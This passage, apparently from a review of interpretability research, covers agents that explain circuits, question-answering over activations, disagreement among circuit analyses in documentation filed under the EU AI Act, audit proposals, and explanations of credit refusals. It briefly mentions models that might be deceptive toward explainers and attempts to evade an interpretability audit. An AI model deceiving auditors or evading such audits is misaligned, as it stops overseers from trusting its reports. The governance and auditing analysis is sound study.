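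*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes the local version in the original terms, with frozen attention patterns and corrections for each layer. The successors have made these graphs more complete, and the graphs take less compute to build, but a reader still has to check the graphs' causal claims against the original model.

### Explanations written by AI agents

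Labelling and grouping features took Ameisen and colleagues hours of expert work for each prompt, so tailoring an account to every audience by hand would be slow. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping related features automatically to reduce the labelling work. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) went further in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* and had a language model do the whole task of explaining a circuit.

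Their agent, HYVE, receives a previously located circuit and example inputs and outputs. For each component, it observes the activations, proposes a role, then writes and runs code for an intervention to test the proposal. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times. Finally, it labels each component with one of five general roles, describes what the component does, and states the task the whole circuit performs.

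Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 small, semi-synthetic transformers with 163 labelled components. Each network began as a short program, for a task such as sorting or counting. Training then made its weights look more natural while preserving the program's structure, so the right explanation is known. The table gives HYVE's results with four language models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the descriptions and tasks, including their own, and the researchers kept the lower of the two scores.

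| Model running HYVE | Correct role labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code that ran | Quality of test plans (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

Always choosing the most common role would be right 44 per cent of the time, so the role labels are less impressive than they look. For the three stronger models, most failures came after the proposal stage. In a sample of 17 components, people judged that nearly all the proposals followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often left part of the proposal unchecked. Newer models may write better code, which would do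 more to fix code that fails to run than tests that are incomplete.

The agents were generally better at describing what a circuit does than how its parts do it. With Gemini, HYVE named 83 per cent of the tasks correctly but scored only 0.59 for its descriptions of components. The same agent could therefore give a regulator a correct sentence about what a circuit does and give an engineer a wrong account of its parts.

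An agent can also get the sentence right without examining the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. It identified as many tasks as HYVE did with the same model, but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

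The models ranked differently when Khan and colleagues tried HYVE on a natural circuit, ten components that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had scored best on descriptions in the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a signal that accompanied the answer as one that caused it. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a good benchmark score will carry over to a real model.

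Using language models as judges adds another uncertainty. Khan and colleagues checked their judges against people and found substantial agreement. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which designs predictive models for AI agents to read, also uses language models to test how interpretable its designs are, but acknowledges that the resulting scores may not reflect what people can understand.

### Answering questions about activations

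HYVE produces the same kind of report for everyone. LatentQA and Activation Oracles (2025) are meant to let people ask their own questions. In both, researchers train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Without reading a graph, an engineer could ask which digits the activations represent, and a regulator could ask whether they contain information about a person's sex.

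The answering model's response may come from its own training rather than from Haiku's activations. If someone asks how those activations represent 36 + 59, a model trained on many arithmetic textbooks could describe a carried 1, as Haiku did. One safeguard would be to ask the same question about activations from an untrained network. If the answer stayed the same, it probably came from the answering model. Flexible alignment maps failed a similar check when they found algorithms in untrained language models.

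Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose explaining a model through conversation with it. Over several turns, the model would infer what the user knows and adapt its explanations, while the user learned how the model works. They hope people could learn concepts this way that no human has yet thought of.

This is the most direct proposal for tailoring explanations to an audience, and the addition example is a strong reason for caution. A model could adapt the story of the carried 1 to a child, an engineer or a regulator, and every version would be wrong about the model. Kim and colleagues accept that the approach may sacrifice completeness and is less suited to high-stakes work when a model might be deceptive. But Haiku's explanation was wrong even though nothing in the exchange suggests an attempt to deceive.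 A model would therefore need access to a tested account of its own workings, as well as being cooperative.

The conversations are also hard to evaluate because the user's replies shape each explanation. Two people may receive different answers for reasons unrelated to the network, so a researcher who tests the system with one group of users cannot assume that another group would learn the same things.

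### Checking that two answers agree

Two answers tailored to different audiences can be tested like rival explanations, by asking what each predicts under an intervention. This is a better check than comparing their wording, which ought to differ. For 36 + 59, an examiner could pose as a pupil in one conversation and as an engineer in another, and ask both times what Haiku would answer if its feature for endings of 6 and 9 were replaced by one for 1 and 3. If the predicted answer is 84 in one conversation and 94 in the other, the explanations conflict, even if each suits its reader.

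Two answers based on the same transcoder share its errors, so their predictions could match and still be wrong about Haiku. Somebody therefore has to run the intervention on Haiku as well. Even if that one test succeeds, other explanations could fit the result, as the non-unique circuits and groups of neurons have shown.

Some pairs of answers share no predictions. A regulator may learn only that the model gets all 10,000 sums right, while an engineer learns which features handle the last digit. To connect these answers, an auditor would need a record of how each was derived, including the model version, the prompts, the features in each group and the pruning threshold. A program could then repeat the calculated steps, but a person would still need to review the choice of groups and labels, where even experts make mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues first labeled the feature for adding 6 and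 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, and corrected the label only after plotting its activity across all 10,000 sums.

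## Circuit findings as technical documentation for auditors and regulators

Regulators and auditors will probably read a sentence about an interpretability finding in a developer's technical documentation, such as "this behaviour depends mainly on a few components in the model's late layers", rather than an attribution graph. If a second competent analyst would have written "early layers" about the same model, regulators can't rely on either sentence.

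Repeated circuit searches on one model often return different lists of connections. Yet researchers could explain copying in a Pythia model the same way whichever list they used, so a short statement for a regulator might stay the same even when the underlying circuits differ. Mahale (2026) tested this possibility in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using statements modelled on the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires.

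### What developers must document under the EU AI Act

Annex IV of the Act lists what the documentation of a high-risk AI system must contain. Two points on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page come closest to interpretability. Point 2(b) covers the design specifications, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, the goal the system optimises, how much its parameters matter, and the expected output.

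Point 2(e), on human oversight, requires an assessment of "the technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs" by the deployers, the organisations that use the system.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change Annex IV. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the wording of both points unchanged.

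The amendment did change when the high-risk duties start. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU laws already cover, such as certain medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Smaller companies can also now give the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission has to create.

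Neither point mentions circuits. A developer could plausibly describe a system's general logic by saying what it is for, what it was trained to optimise and which inputs it uses. Mahale describes the documentation as an account of how a system reaches its decisions, and omits the words "by the deployers" when quoting point 2(e). This makes the Act look closer to requiring a description of the mechanism than it is. The study is therefore best read as a test of what would happen if developers chose to support their documentation with circuits.

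The amended Act puts some systems under the direct supervision of the EU's AI Office, including those whose developer also built the general-purpose model inside them. For these systems, the AI Office can order companies to provide explanations. Companies would have reason to be careful in their replies, because incorrect or misleading information can lead to fines.

### From a circuit to a statement

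Mahale used the smallest version of GPT-2 and the familiar task of naming the person who receives something. An analyst who looks for a circuit for this task has to make seven choices:

- which search method to use
- how to switch off the connections outside the circuit
- which corrupted prompts to take replacement activations from
- which metric to judge the circuit by
- how high the circuit must score, which determines its size
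- which version of the prompts to use
- which random sample of prompts to use

Every option in the study came from a published implementation. Of the seven ways to switch off connections, five work with any of four kinds of corrupted prompt and two use none, which gives 22 combinations. With seven search methods, two prompt versions and five samples, that makes 1,540 searches. Judging each search by four metrics and three thresholds gives 18,480 analyses.

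One of the search methods crashed every time because of an error in the software library. Mahale left the error in place because the study was also testing the library, and continued with the remaining 15,840 analyses. An auditor would want to know that a documented option in a research tool doesn't run on the tool's own standard task.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a structured statement. The version for someone who oversees the system has three levels of detail. The coarsest shows whether the circuit lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The next adds whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, and the finest adds which part of the prompt matters most. A second version, for people affected by a decision, starts with the part of the prompt that matters most.

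These statements form a small layered explanation, because each one follows by a published rule from the more detailed one below it. In the account of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, people chose the groups and the wording. Mahale also avoided having a language model write the statements, because variation in its wording could not have been separated from variation in the circuits.

Before the main runs, Mahale committed to an analysis plan under which the statements would count as unstable if more than 20 per cent of pairs of analyses disagreed. The plan included two draft abstracts, one for each outcome, so that neither result could be presented afterwards as a surprise.

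### How often two analysts would agree

In 52 per cent of the analyses, no circuit met the threshold, so the analyst would have had nothing to file. The other 7,561 each produced a statement. The flip rate is the chance that two of them, picked at random, produced different ones:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of analyses, n is the number that produced a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. For example, if eight of ten analyses produce one statement and two produce another, F is 1 − (56 + 2)/90, or about 36 per cent.

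At the middle level of detail, the flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The table shows the statements behind it.

| Where the circuit mainly lies | Size | Share of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers | Sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers | Moderate | 8.7% |
| Late layers | Distributed | 6.5% |
| Early layers | Sparse | 6.3% |
| Four other combinations | | 9.0% |

Fewer than 20 per cent of all analyses, including those that found no circuit, produced the most common statement. Moving the boundaries between the size classes made little difference to the flip rate, which stayed between 70 and 77 per cent.

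The next table shows how much disagreement would remain if a regulator required everyone to make one of the choices the same way.

| Choice that everyone makes in the same way | Flip rate that remains |
|---|---|
| Metric | 59.4% |
| How to switch off connections | 70.1% |
| Search method | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt version | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |

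The metric matters most, partly because some metrics yield a circuit more often than others. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance suffers without the circuit, almost always yielded one. Sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs by itself, yielded none in 78 per cent of cases. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for just over half of the statements, although only a quarter of the analyses used it.

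The typical pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of the connections that appeared in either one. The copying circuits in Pythia overlapped far more, but they all came from the same search settings. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an analyst's settings can change a circuit much more than the choice of inputs does.

### Whether coarser wording removes the disagreement

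A regulator may not need to know whether a circuit is sparse or distributed, so Mahale calculated the flip rate at each level of detail for both kinds of reader. With k possible statements, the rate can't go noticeably above 1 − 1/k, which the table lists as the maximum.

| Reader | Detail | Different statements | Flip rate | Maximum | Share of the most common statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
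| Overseer | Coarse | 3 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| Overseer | Medium | 9 | 73.2% | 88.9% | 41.1% |
| Overseer | Fine | 12 | 76.8% | 91.7% | 41.1% |
| Affected person | Coarse | 2 | 39.5% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Affected person | Medium | 4 | 66.0% | 75.0% | 48.8% |
| Affected person | Fine | 8 | 67.4% | 87.5% | 47.9% |

The analysts disagree in every version. Coarser wording lowers the flip rate, but mostly because it leaves them fewer ways to differ. For the overseer, the flip rate is 86 per cent of its maximum with the coarse statements and 82 per cent with the medium ones, so by this measure dropping the size brought the analysts no closer together.

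If the wording were made even coarser, analysts would eventually agree on it, but it would be uninformative, as in the remainder example. For example, every analyst could accept "some parts of the model matter more than others for this behaviour".

A coarse statement about the algorithm might do better. The overseer's statements all begin with the circuit's location, whereas point 2(b) is about a system's general logic. "The model finds the name that appears only once and copies it" would be closer to describing that logic, and more useful to most readers. Analysts who disagree about layers might still agree on this statement, as they could about copying in Pythia, but Mahale didn't test statements about the algorithm.

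### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

Of the two most common statements, one places the behaviour in early layers and the other places it in late layers, and Mahale considers them contradictory. Judging by the counts, many of these statements seem to describe circuits of very different sizes. The study counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 of these connections produced the same statement, which must have been "early layers, distributed" for the totals to add up. These large circuits therefore account for 87 per cent of the analyses that gave that statement, while the "sparse" statements come from small circuits.

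An analyst who lists the ten most important connections is answering a different question from one who lists 10,000, so both accounts could be correct. The medium statements include a size class, so an attentive reader would notice the difference. The coarse statements leave it out, so the regulator sees only "early" in one document and "late" in another, and the simpler language can make compatible findings seem to conflict.

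When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.5 per cent, still above the plan's limit of 20 per cent. Circuits with at least 5,000 connections never disagreed, while the overall rate among smaller circuits of equal size was about 45 per cent. The agreement among the largest circuits is not very reassuring, because random selections of that size also always produced a single statement. Selections that large touch every attention head and MLP block, which leaves little room for their statements to differ.

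Circuit size also distorts the comparison with chance. Across all sizes, the circuits disagreed slightly more often than random circuits of matching sizes (73 per cent against 68). But when Mahale held size constant, they disagreed much less often than random ones (27 per cent against 42). So the searches find real information about the model, even though the statements based on it are unstable.

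Many of the circuits also performed too poorly for a careful analyst to submit. About a third had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits produced the right name about 51 per cent of the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names. Accuracy rose with circuit size, reaching 95 per cent. The overall flip rate therefore probably overstates the disagreement among analysts who first check that their circuit can do the task.

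The weak circuits also affect the study's answer to the objection that the analysts may have been describing one mechanism in different words. Makou and colleagues had found that circuits with different connections could be interchangeable. Mahale replies that these circuits didn't get the same prompts right. They agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

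This shows that the circuits behave differently when run alone. It is weaker evidence that they belong to different mechanisms, because a circuit too small to do the task will agree with others only by chance, whichever mechanism it came from. For the large circuits, a low kappa means only that their few mistakes fall on different prompts. A more direct test would be to add one circuit's connections to another and measure the benefit, as Makou and colleagues did.

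The flip rate also depends on treating all the settings as equally likely. Analysts who follow the same conventions would agree more often than the flip rate implies. But a developer who prefers a particular answer could search for settings that produce it, and each would have a published precedent. A regulator has more reason to worry about that developer than about two analysts who choose settings at random.

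The results cover one small model and one task, and Mahale says the effect of scale is hard to predict. A committed plan sets out 924 searches for a replication on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but the replication had not started when the paper appeared.

### A test of whether a statement is fit to file

Mahale proposes a rule that a standards body could adopt. If a regulator tolerates disagreement from a share α of analyses, a statement is "filable" when at least 1 − α of them produce it. Mahale tested tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent. None of the six versions in the table passed, since the best reached only 72.9 per cent.

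To apply the rule, a developer would list every choice an analyst has to make and every option a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option. She would publish the program that turns circuits into statements, run the whole set of analyses, and report how often the most common statement came up, the flip rate, the share of analyses that failed under each option, and separate results for groups such as circuits of equal size. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which method is correct, so the rule would be practical for an office without interpretability researchers.

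However, the rule rewards vague statements, because analysts agree most easily on a claim with little content. The developer also draws up the list of options, and if she included only settings that produce very large circuits, the statements could all agree, as they did for the largest circuits in this study. An auditor would therefore need to check what she left out as well as what she reported.

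Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that analysts will agree or that the statement is true. When eight of ten analysts agree, the statement passes at the 20 per cent tolerance, but two analysts chosen at random would still disagree 36 per cent of the time. Most analysts can also agree on a false statement if the common methods share a flaw. The rule measures whether a second analyst would report the same thing, which an auditor needs to know, but testing whether the statement is true still requires interventions on the model.

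The compute required could be a problem for bigger models. A developer would have to run hundreds of searches instead of one, and the searches take most of the compute. According to Mahale, calculating the agreement afterwards takes little.

### A form that marks each item by recipient

The EU already uses a layered scheme for documenting general-purpose models, such as large language models. Article 53 of the Act sets duties for their developers, separate from the Annex IV requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) offers a voluntary way to meet some of the Article 53 duties and includes a form for recording the information.

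The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* uses crosses to mark whether each entry should go to the AI Office, national authorities, or downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own systems). Developers should give downstream providers their entries without waiting to be asked. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office makes a request stating its legal basis and purpose, so national authorities have to go through the AI Office.

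The scheme works because it is simple. A developer keeps one record and each recipient reads a selection from it, much as Railton imagined listeners receiving parts of one long explanation. When the AI Office and a downstream provider receive the same item, they read the same text, so their versions can't conflict.

But the *Model Documentation Form* appears to contain no causal account of the trained network. Dastra's online copy begins with the company's legal name, the model's name and evidence of where the model came from. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the form covers the model's architecture and design, training, data sources and energy use. A description of the architecture covers how many layers a model has and how they connect, but not what those layers learned to do.

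The form therefore avoids the hardest part of layering, which is translating a detailed account into a simpler one and checking the translation. If a developer added an entry on how the model reaches a certain kind of answer, a downstream provider would probably need a shorter version than the AI Office would, and someone would have to show that the shorter version followed from the longer one.

Downstream providers may want such an entry. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model. Under Annex IV, the toolmaker has to describe the tool's general logic, although it didn't train the model. The European Union now requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the toolmaker needs to comply. The Act doesn't say that this information must include a causal explanation, so the toolmaker would have to negotiate for one.

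### Translations that state how much they cover

*Explanation Multiplicity* tests whether analysts agree, and the form controls who reads what, but neither shows how much of a network's behaviour a simplified statement accounts for. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (2026) proposes eight requirements for audits of a model's internals, including an estimate of that proportion.

Domain experts, such as doctors or lawyers, would define the safety properties that matter. Technical auditors would then locate and validate the relevant circuits, explain them in the experts' terms, and estimate how much the explanation covers. If the developers then corrected a fault, someone would verify that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

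Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model's advice on scans depends on a patient's ethnicity. The auditors translate a circuit into the statement that the model recommends a scan when the symptoms match one of five patterns. They then vary the symptoms, and the statement correctly predicts the new advice in 80 of 100 tests. From this coverage estimate of 80 per cent, the hospital can see that the five patterns don't fully explain the model's advice.

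It doesn't show what happens in the other 20 tests. Ethnicity might affect the advice in all of them or in none. Gross and colleagues faced the same problem with the unexplained parts of their models and solved it by assuming the worst. A hospital that can't do the same should ask the auditors to examine the remaining cases for the property it cares about, rather than accept a high percentage as a sign of safety.

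The percentage also needs a definition, because the same circuit can score very differently under different methods, as the core of the copying circuits did. A developer could choose the most favourable number unless she has to state in the documentation how she calculated it. More than one statement can also have full coverage, as the thousands of explanations of the XOR network show. An auditor would therefore want to know both how much of the behaviour a statement covers and how often other defensible analyses would produce it.

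*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* acknowledges that current methods fail two of its requirements. They cannot automatically locate circuits in large models, and they cannot faithfully translate explanations into domain concepts and measure their coverage. The layered scheme depends on meeting the second requirement. Anthropic's final diagrams of Haiku, for example, came without a coverage measurement. The paper also discusses explanations that look convincing but are wrong, and attempts to evade an audit. A coverage figure would not necessarily reveal either problem.

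### Keeping a public record of what each claim depends on

An auditor who reads a well-supported claim today may not hear about it if somebody refutes it next year. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) start from the two rival accounts of networks that combine shuffles, which both passed peer review before a third paper reconciled them. They argue that people who must decide whether to use a model in medicine or finance can't depend on a third paper appearing.

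Their first proposal is a public platform where researchers can post and criticise results at any time. It would hold evidence that rarely becomes a paper, such as failed replications, small corrections and unfinished experiments. Much of this evidence is now scattered across forums, chat servers and social media, where it is hard to find and easily lost. A regulator who reads only the published paper may therefore miss problems with a method that engineers who follow those discussions already know about.

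Lan and colleagues then want researchers to turn what they learn on the platform into guidelines for auditors. For example, an auditor should check that researchers tested their method on random models, reported cases where it failed, and used interventions instead of relying on correlations. For circuits, the auditor should also check that researchers tried several kinds of corrupted prompt and recorded how the results varied. Biologists and doctors already have similar standards, including a list of the minimum information to report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once.

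The third proposal is a system that records what each claim depends on, down to particular experiments and plots. If researchers later found an assumption false, the system would mark every claim based on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. AI agents could trace the long chains of dependence and rerun code, while people checked the agents' work.

This would let a regulator who reads only the top layer of an explanation learn that someone had overturned the evidence for a circuit, without having to understand the circuit. But she would learn this only if somebody had entered the dependency in the record, and the record can't show that its claims were true to begin with.

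Lan and colleagues acknowledge several problems that they do not claim to have solved. The platform needs many active users, whom they have not yet recruited. Researchers currently get little credit for checking other people's work, so the proposal includes public profiles that would record reviews and partial contributions. Regulators would also need to know who writes the guidelines and how to enforce them without discouraging new methods. Exhaustive checks of the largest models may require too much computation. The team says that nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

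Lan and colleagues also reply to two objections. The first is that practical success is enough: if researchers can steer a model, their explanation must be good. They answer that someone still has to define success and check that the tests resemble real use. The second is that standards would hold back a young field. They answer that guidelines should set only minimal requirements, leave everything else to researchers, and never serve as a final verdict on a study.

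Mahale's results weaken that second reply. A guideline that only made every analyst use the same corrupted prompts would leave the flip rate at about 71 per cent. Fixing the metric would still leave it at 59 per cent. Minimal guidelines may suit researchers, who benefit from trying different methods, but an auditor who wants a second analyst to reach the same statement would need much stricter ones. Alternatively, developers could remain free to choose their methods and report how much their statement changes under other defensible choices.

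## A credit decision explained to a developer, a loan officer, an auditor and the applicant

The documentation that developers file with regulators describes a system in general, but a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. Credit models can be small enough to read directly. If audiences still need different information about such a model, the reason can't be that nobody understands how it works.

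### One formula and three questions

Suppose a bank approves an applicant when

0.05 × income − 0.04 × credit used ≥ 0

Income is in thousands, and credit used is a percentage of the applicant's credit limit. An applicant with an income of 40 who uses 60 per cent of her credit scores 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the bank refuses her. She would have passed with an income of 48, or with credit use of 50 per cent. Smaller changes to both would also have worked, such as an income of 44 and credit use of 55 per cent.

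The developer can use the same formula to see how the bank scores every applicant. Each extra thousand of income makes up for another 1.25 percentage points of credit used. If she reduced the 0.04 to 0.03, this applicant would score 0.2 and pass. The formula is a complete causal model of the score, and both the developer and the applicant can get their answers from it.

The auditor asks whether the bank wrongly refuses women more often than men, where a refusal is wrong if the applicant would have repaid the loan. The formula does not include sex, but women and men may have different incomes or use different shares of their available credit. The table gives invented figures for two towns where the bank uses the same formula.

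| | Women who would have repaid but were refused | Men who would have repaid but were refused |
|---|---|---|
| First town | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Second town | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The auditor can't work out these figures from the formula. She needs data on who applied, the sex of each applicant, and who would have repaid. The last is especially hard to get, because applicants the bank refused never had a loan to repay. A larger causal model that also covered incomes, borrowing and repayment might answer her question, but most of it would describe the town's residents rather than the bank's formula.

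### Choosing the main reason for a refusal

Lenders in the United States send refused applicants a notice with the main reasons for the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing those reasons. The paper argues that testing whether an explanation is faithful involves several choices, including what to compare the applicant with. Justifying these choices requires considering what the explanation is about, which rules govern the notice, and what the notice is for.

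The invented formula shows why the comparison matters. The table compares the refused applicant with two people whom the bank would approve.

| Approved person | Points she loses through income | Points she loses through credit use |
|---|---|---|
| Income 60, credit use 50% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Income 45, credit use 30% | 0.25 | 1.2 |

Her main problem is her income in the first comparison and her credit use in the second. Both statements are correct, since they answer different versions of the question "why me and not them?" The formula gives the numbers for either version, but the bank or the law has to determine which one belongs in the notice.

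### IBM's tutorial and the models behind it

In August 2019, IBM released AI Explainability 360, a toolkit for explaining machine learning systems. According to a description quoted in AIwire (2019), no single approach to explanation works best, and the right choice depends partly on who is asking. The toolkit's credit tutorial applies this idea to a data scientist, a loan officer and a bank customer.

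The tutorial uses 10,459 real applications from homeowners who wanted to borrow against their homes. The task is to predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The data scientist gets general rules, the loan officer sees similar past cases, and the customer learns which changes would have led to approval, but these explanations do not all describe the same trained model.

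| Reader | Explanation | Model it describes | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Two simple rules | Boolean rule model | 69.7% |
| Data scientist | A weighted sum of 36 terms | Logistic rule model | 72.6% |
| Loan officer | Five similar past cases | Neural network | 72.2% |
| Customer | Changes that would have led to approval | The same neural network | 72.2% |

The Boolean model rejects anyone with a risk score of 75 or less and at most 17 satisfactory credit accounts. It also rejects anyone with more than 17 such accounts and a risk score of 72 or less. (A higher risk score is better.)

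The tutorial follows applicant 1272, who has a risk score of 65 and 17 satisfactory accounts. The Boolean model and the neural network both reject this applicant, but they disagree about similar people. The closest past case the loan officer sees has a risk score of 73 and 19 satisfactory accounts. The network rejects that person, but the Boolean model would approve them.

The models also lead to different advice. The network would have approved applicant 1272 with a risk score of 81, just over 21 satisfactory accounts, and an average credit history of 66 months instead of 52. The Boolean rules would have required only a risk score of 76. An applicant who followed the Boolean rules could therefore reapply and be rejected again if the bank used the network.

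The consequences could be worse for a regulator. The tutorial mentions that a data scientist may have to present the model to a regulator who checks compliance. If she presented the two rules while the bank used the network, the regulator would approve a model that the bank doesn't use. The rules and the network's advice describe different models, so they are neither rival nor complementary explanations.

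The tutorial mixes methods because it was written to demonstrate several of them, so the mixture is not evidence that the three readers need separate models. The logistic model was about as accurate as the network, and people can read it. The bank could have used it for all three readers, calculating the changes an applicant would need from its 36 terms and using its predictions to choose past cases.

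The loan officer would still need the training data, because a model doesn't contain the past cases. The tutorial labels all five of these cases "Bad" in a column that elsewhere records whether people paid on time, but in this table records the network's own prediction. She could easily conclude that five similar people had failed to pay, when the table shows only that the network would reject them too.

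She might also want to know how certain the prediction is. The tutorial prints 0.41 for "Bad" and −0.39 for "Good" and calls them probabilities, although a probability can't be negative. Converting them in the standard way gives a 69 per cent chance of "Bad". *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) points out that somebody has to check such figures against actual outcomes before people rely on them. This check again requires data on outcomes as well as the model.

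An auditor would have the opposite problem with this dataset, which includes repayment outcomes but doesn't record sex or ethnicity in any of its 23 input fields. Even with the network, the applications and the outcomes, she couldn't compare error rates between sexes or ethnic groups.

### Advice that an applicant can follow

The changes suggested to applicant 1272 correctly describe the network, but they are poor advice. The applicant can't set the risk score directly, because it combines other information about credit risk. Opening enough accounts to reach 21 satisfactory ones would probably shorten the average credit history, which is supposed to get longer. The suggested profile also has more satisfactory accounts than total accounts. Some real records have the same mismatch, so the two fields may count different things. But the tutorial also left out an optional component that helps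 keep suggestions realistic.

The applicant may also need to change less than this, because the search looked for a profile that the network would approve by a comfortable margin. The tutorial adds that its explanations can vary a little because the search may find different solutions.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes a case in which giving an applicant a true reason doesn't help them. In its example, based on US housing rules, an applicant is ineligible for two separate reasons, the family's net assets and the applicant's ownership of a property suitable to live in. An explanation that gives either reason is correct, but an applicant who changes only what it mentions is still ineligible. The paper shows that every single-reason explanation fails in this way when there are at least two sufficient reasons and no two of them share a feature. An examiner can find such cases from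 the rules, without running a model.

Even workable advice doesn't help everyone equally. At a workshop held by Bhatt and colleagues, 33 participants discussed a tool that explains why it rejected people's applications to rent a flat. They expected brokers and well-informed applicants to use the explanations to improve their next application, but disadvantaged applicants to be no better off. Nobody could predict this difference from the tool's causal model alone, because it depends on what applicants know and can afford.

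Some applicants want to challenge a decision rather than try again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates three purposes of explanation: justifying the use of a model, helping people get a better result in future, and helping them contest a past result. Suppose the first applicant's income was really 50, but the bank recorded 40. With the right figure, she would have scored 0.1 and passed. The formula shows that the error changed the decision, but she needs a payslip to prove that the bank made the error. If she objects to the bank judging anyone by credit use, the formula can't settle the matter, because it doesn't include the reasons for using it.

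### What the Court of Justice of the European Union requires

A case about a mobile phone contract centred on an explanation that didn't match the real calculation. An Austrian operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which produced the assessment, told her it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. But the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

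An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. When CK tried to enforce that decision, another court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check the answer. CK would then have received almost the whole causal model, along with data about other people.

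In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. The right exists mainly so that they can express their view and contest the decision. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and a complex calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining.

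The judges added that a company can't meet this duty merely by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a score like CK's, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the invented case, the bank could tell the applicant that she would have passed with credit use of 50 per cent instead of 60. Most people would find that easier to use than two weights and a threshold.

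Because of the words "actually applied", a bank in the IBM example that made its decisions with the neural network but explained them with the Boolean rules would probably not meet the standard, however clear the rules were. The CJEU similarly required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the real result, which differed from the one it gave CK.

A short explanation is easier to understand but harder to verify. If the bank tells the applicant that credit use of 50 per cent would have been enough, she can't check the claim without seeing the formula or applying again. Companies may also object that the formula is a trade secret or that checking it would reveal other people's data. The CJEU held that a company making this objection must give the protected information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the applicant may see.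 The CJEU also ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

This arrangement resembles a layered explanation. The applicant reads a short account, and a court can compare it with the formula from which it should follow. But an authority or court can make that comparison only if the case reaches it, so most applicants will have to trust the lender. The arrangement would also work less well for a large neural network, because a judge could not check the short account by reading billions of weights. An expert would have to run the network on the changed data.

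### When a loan officer makes the final decision

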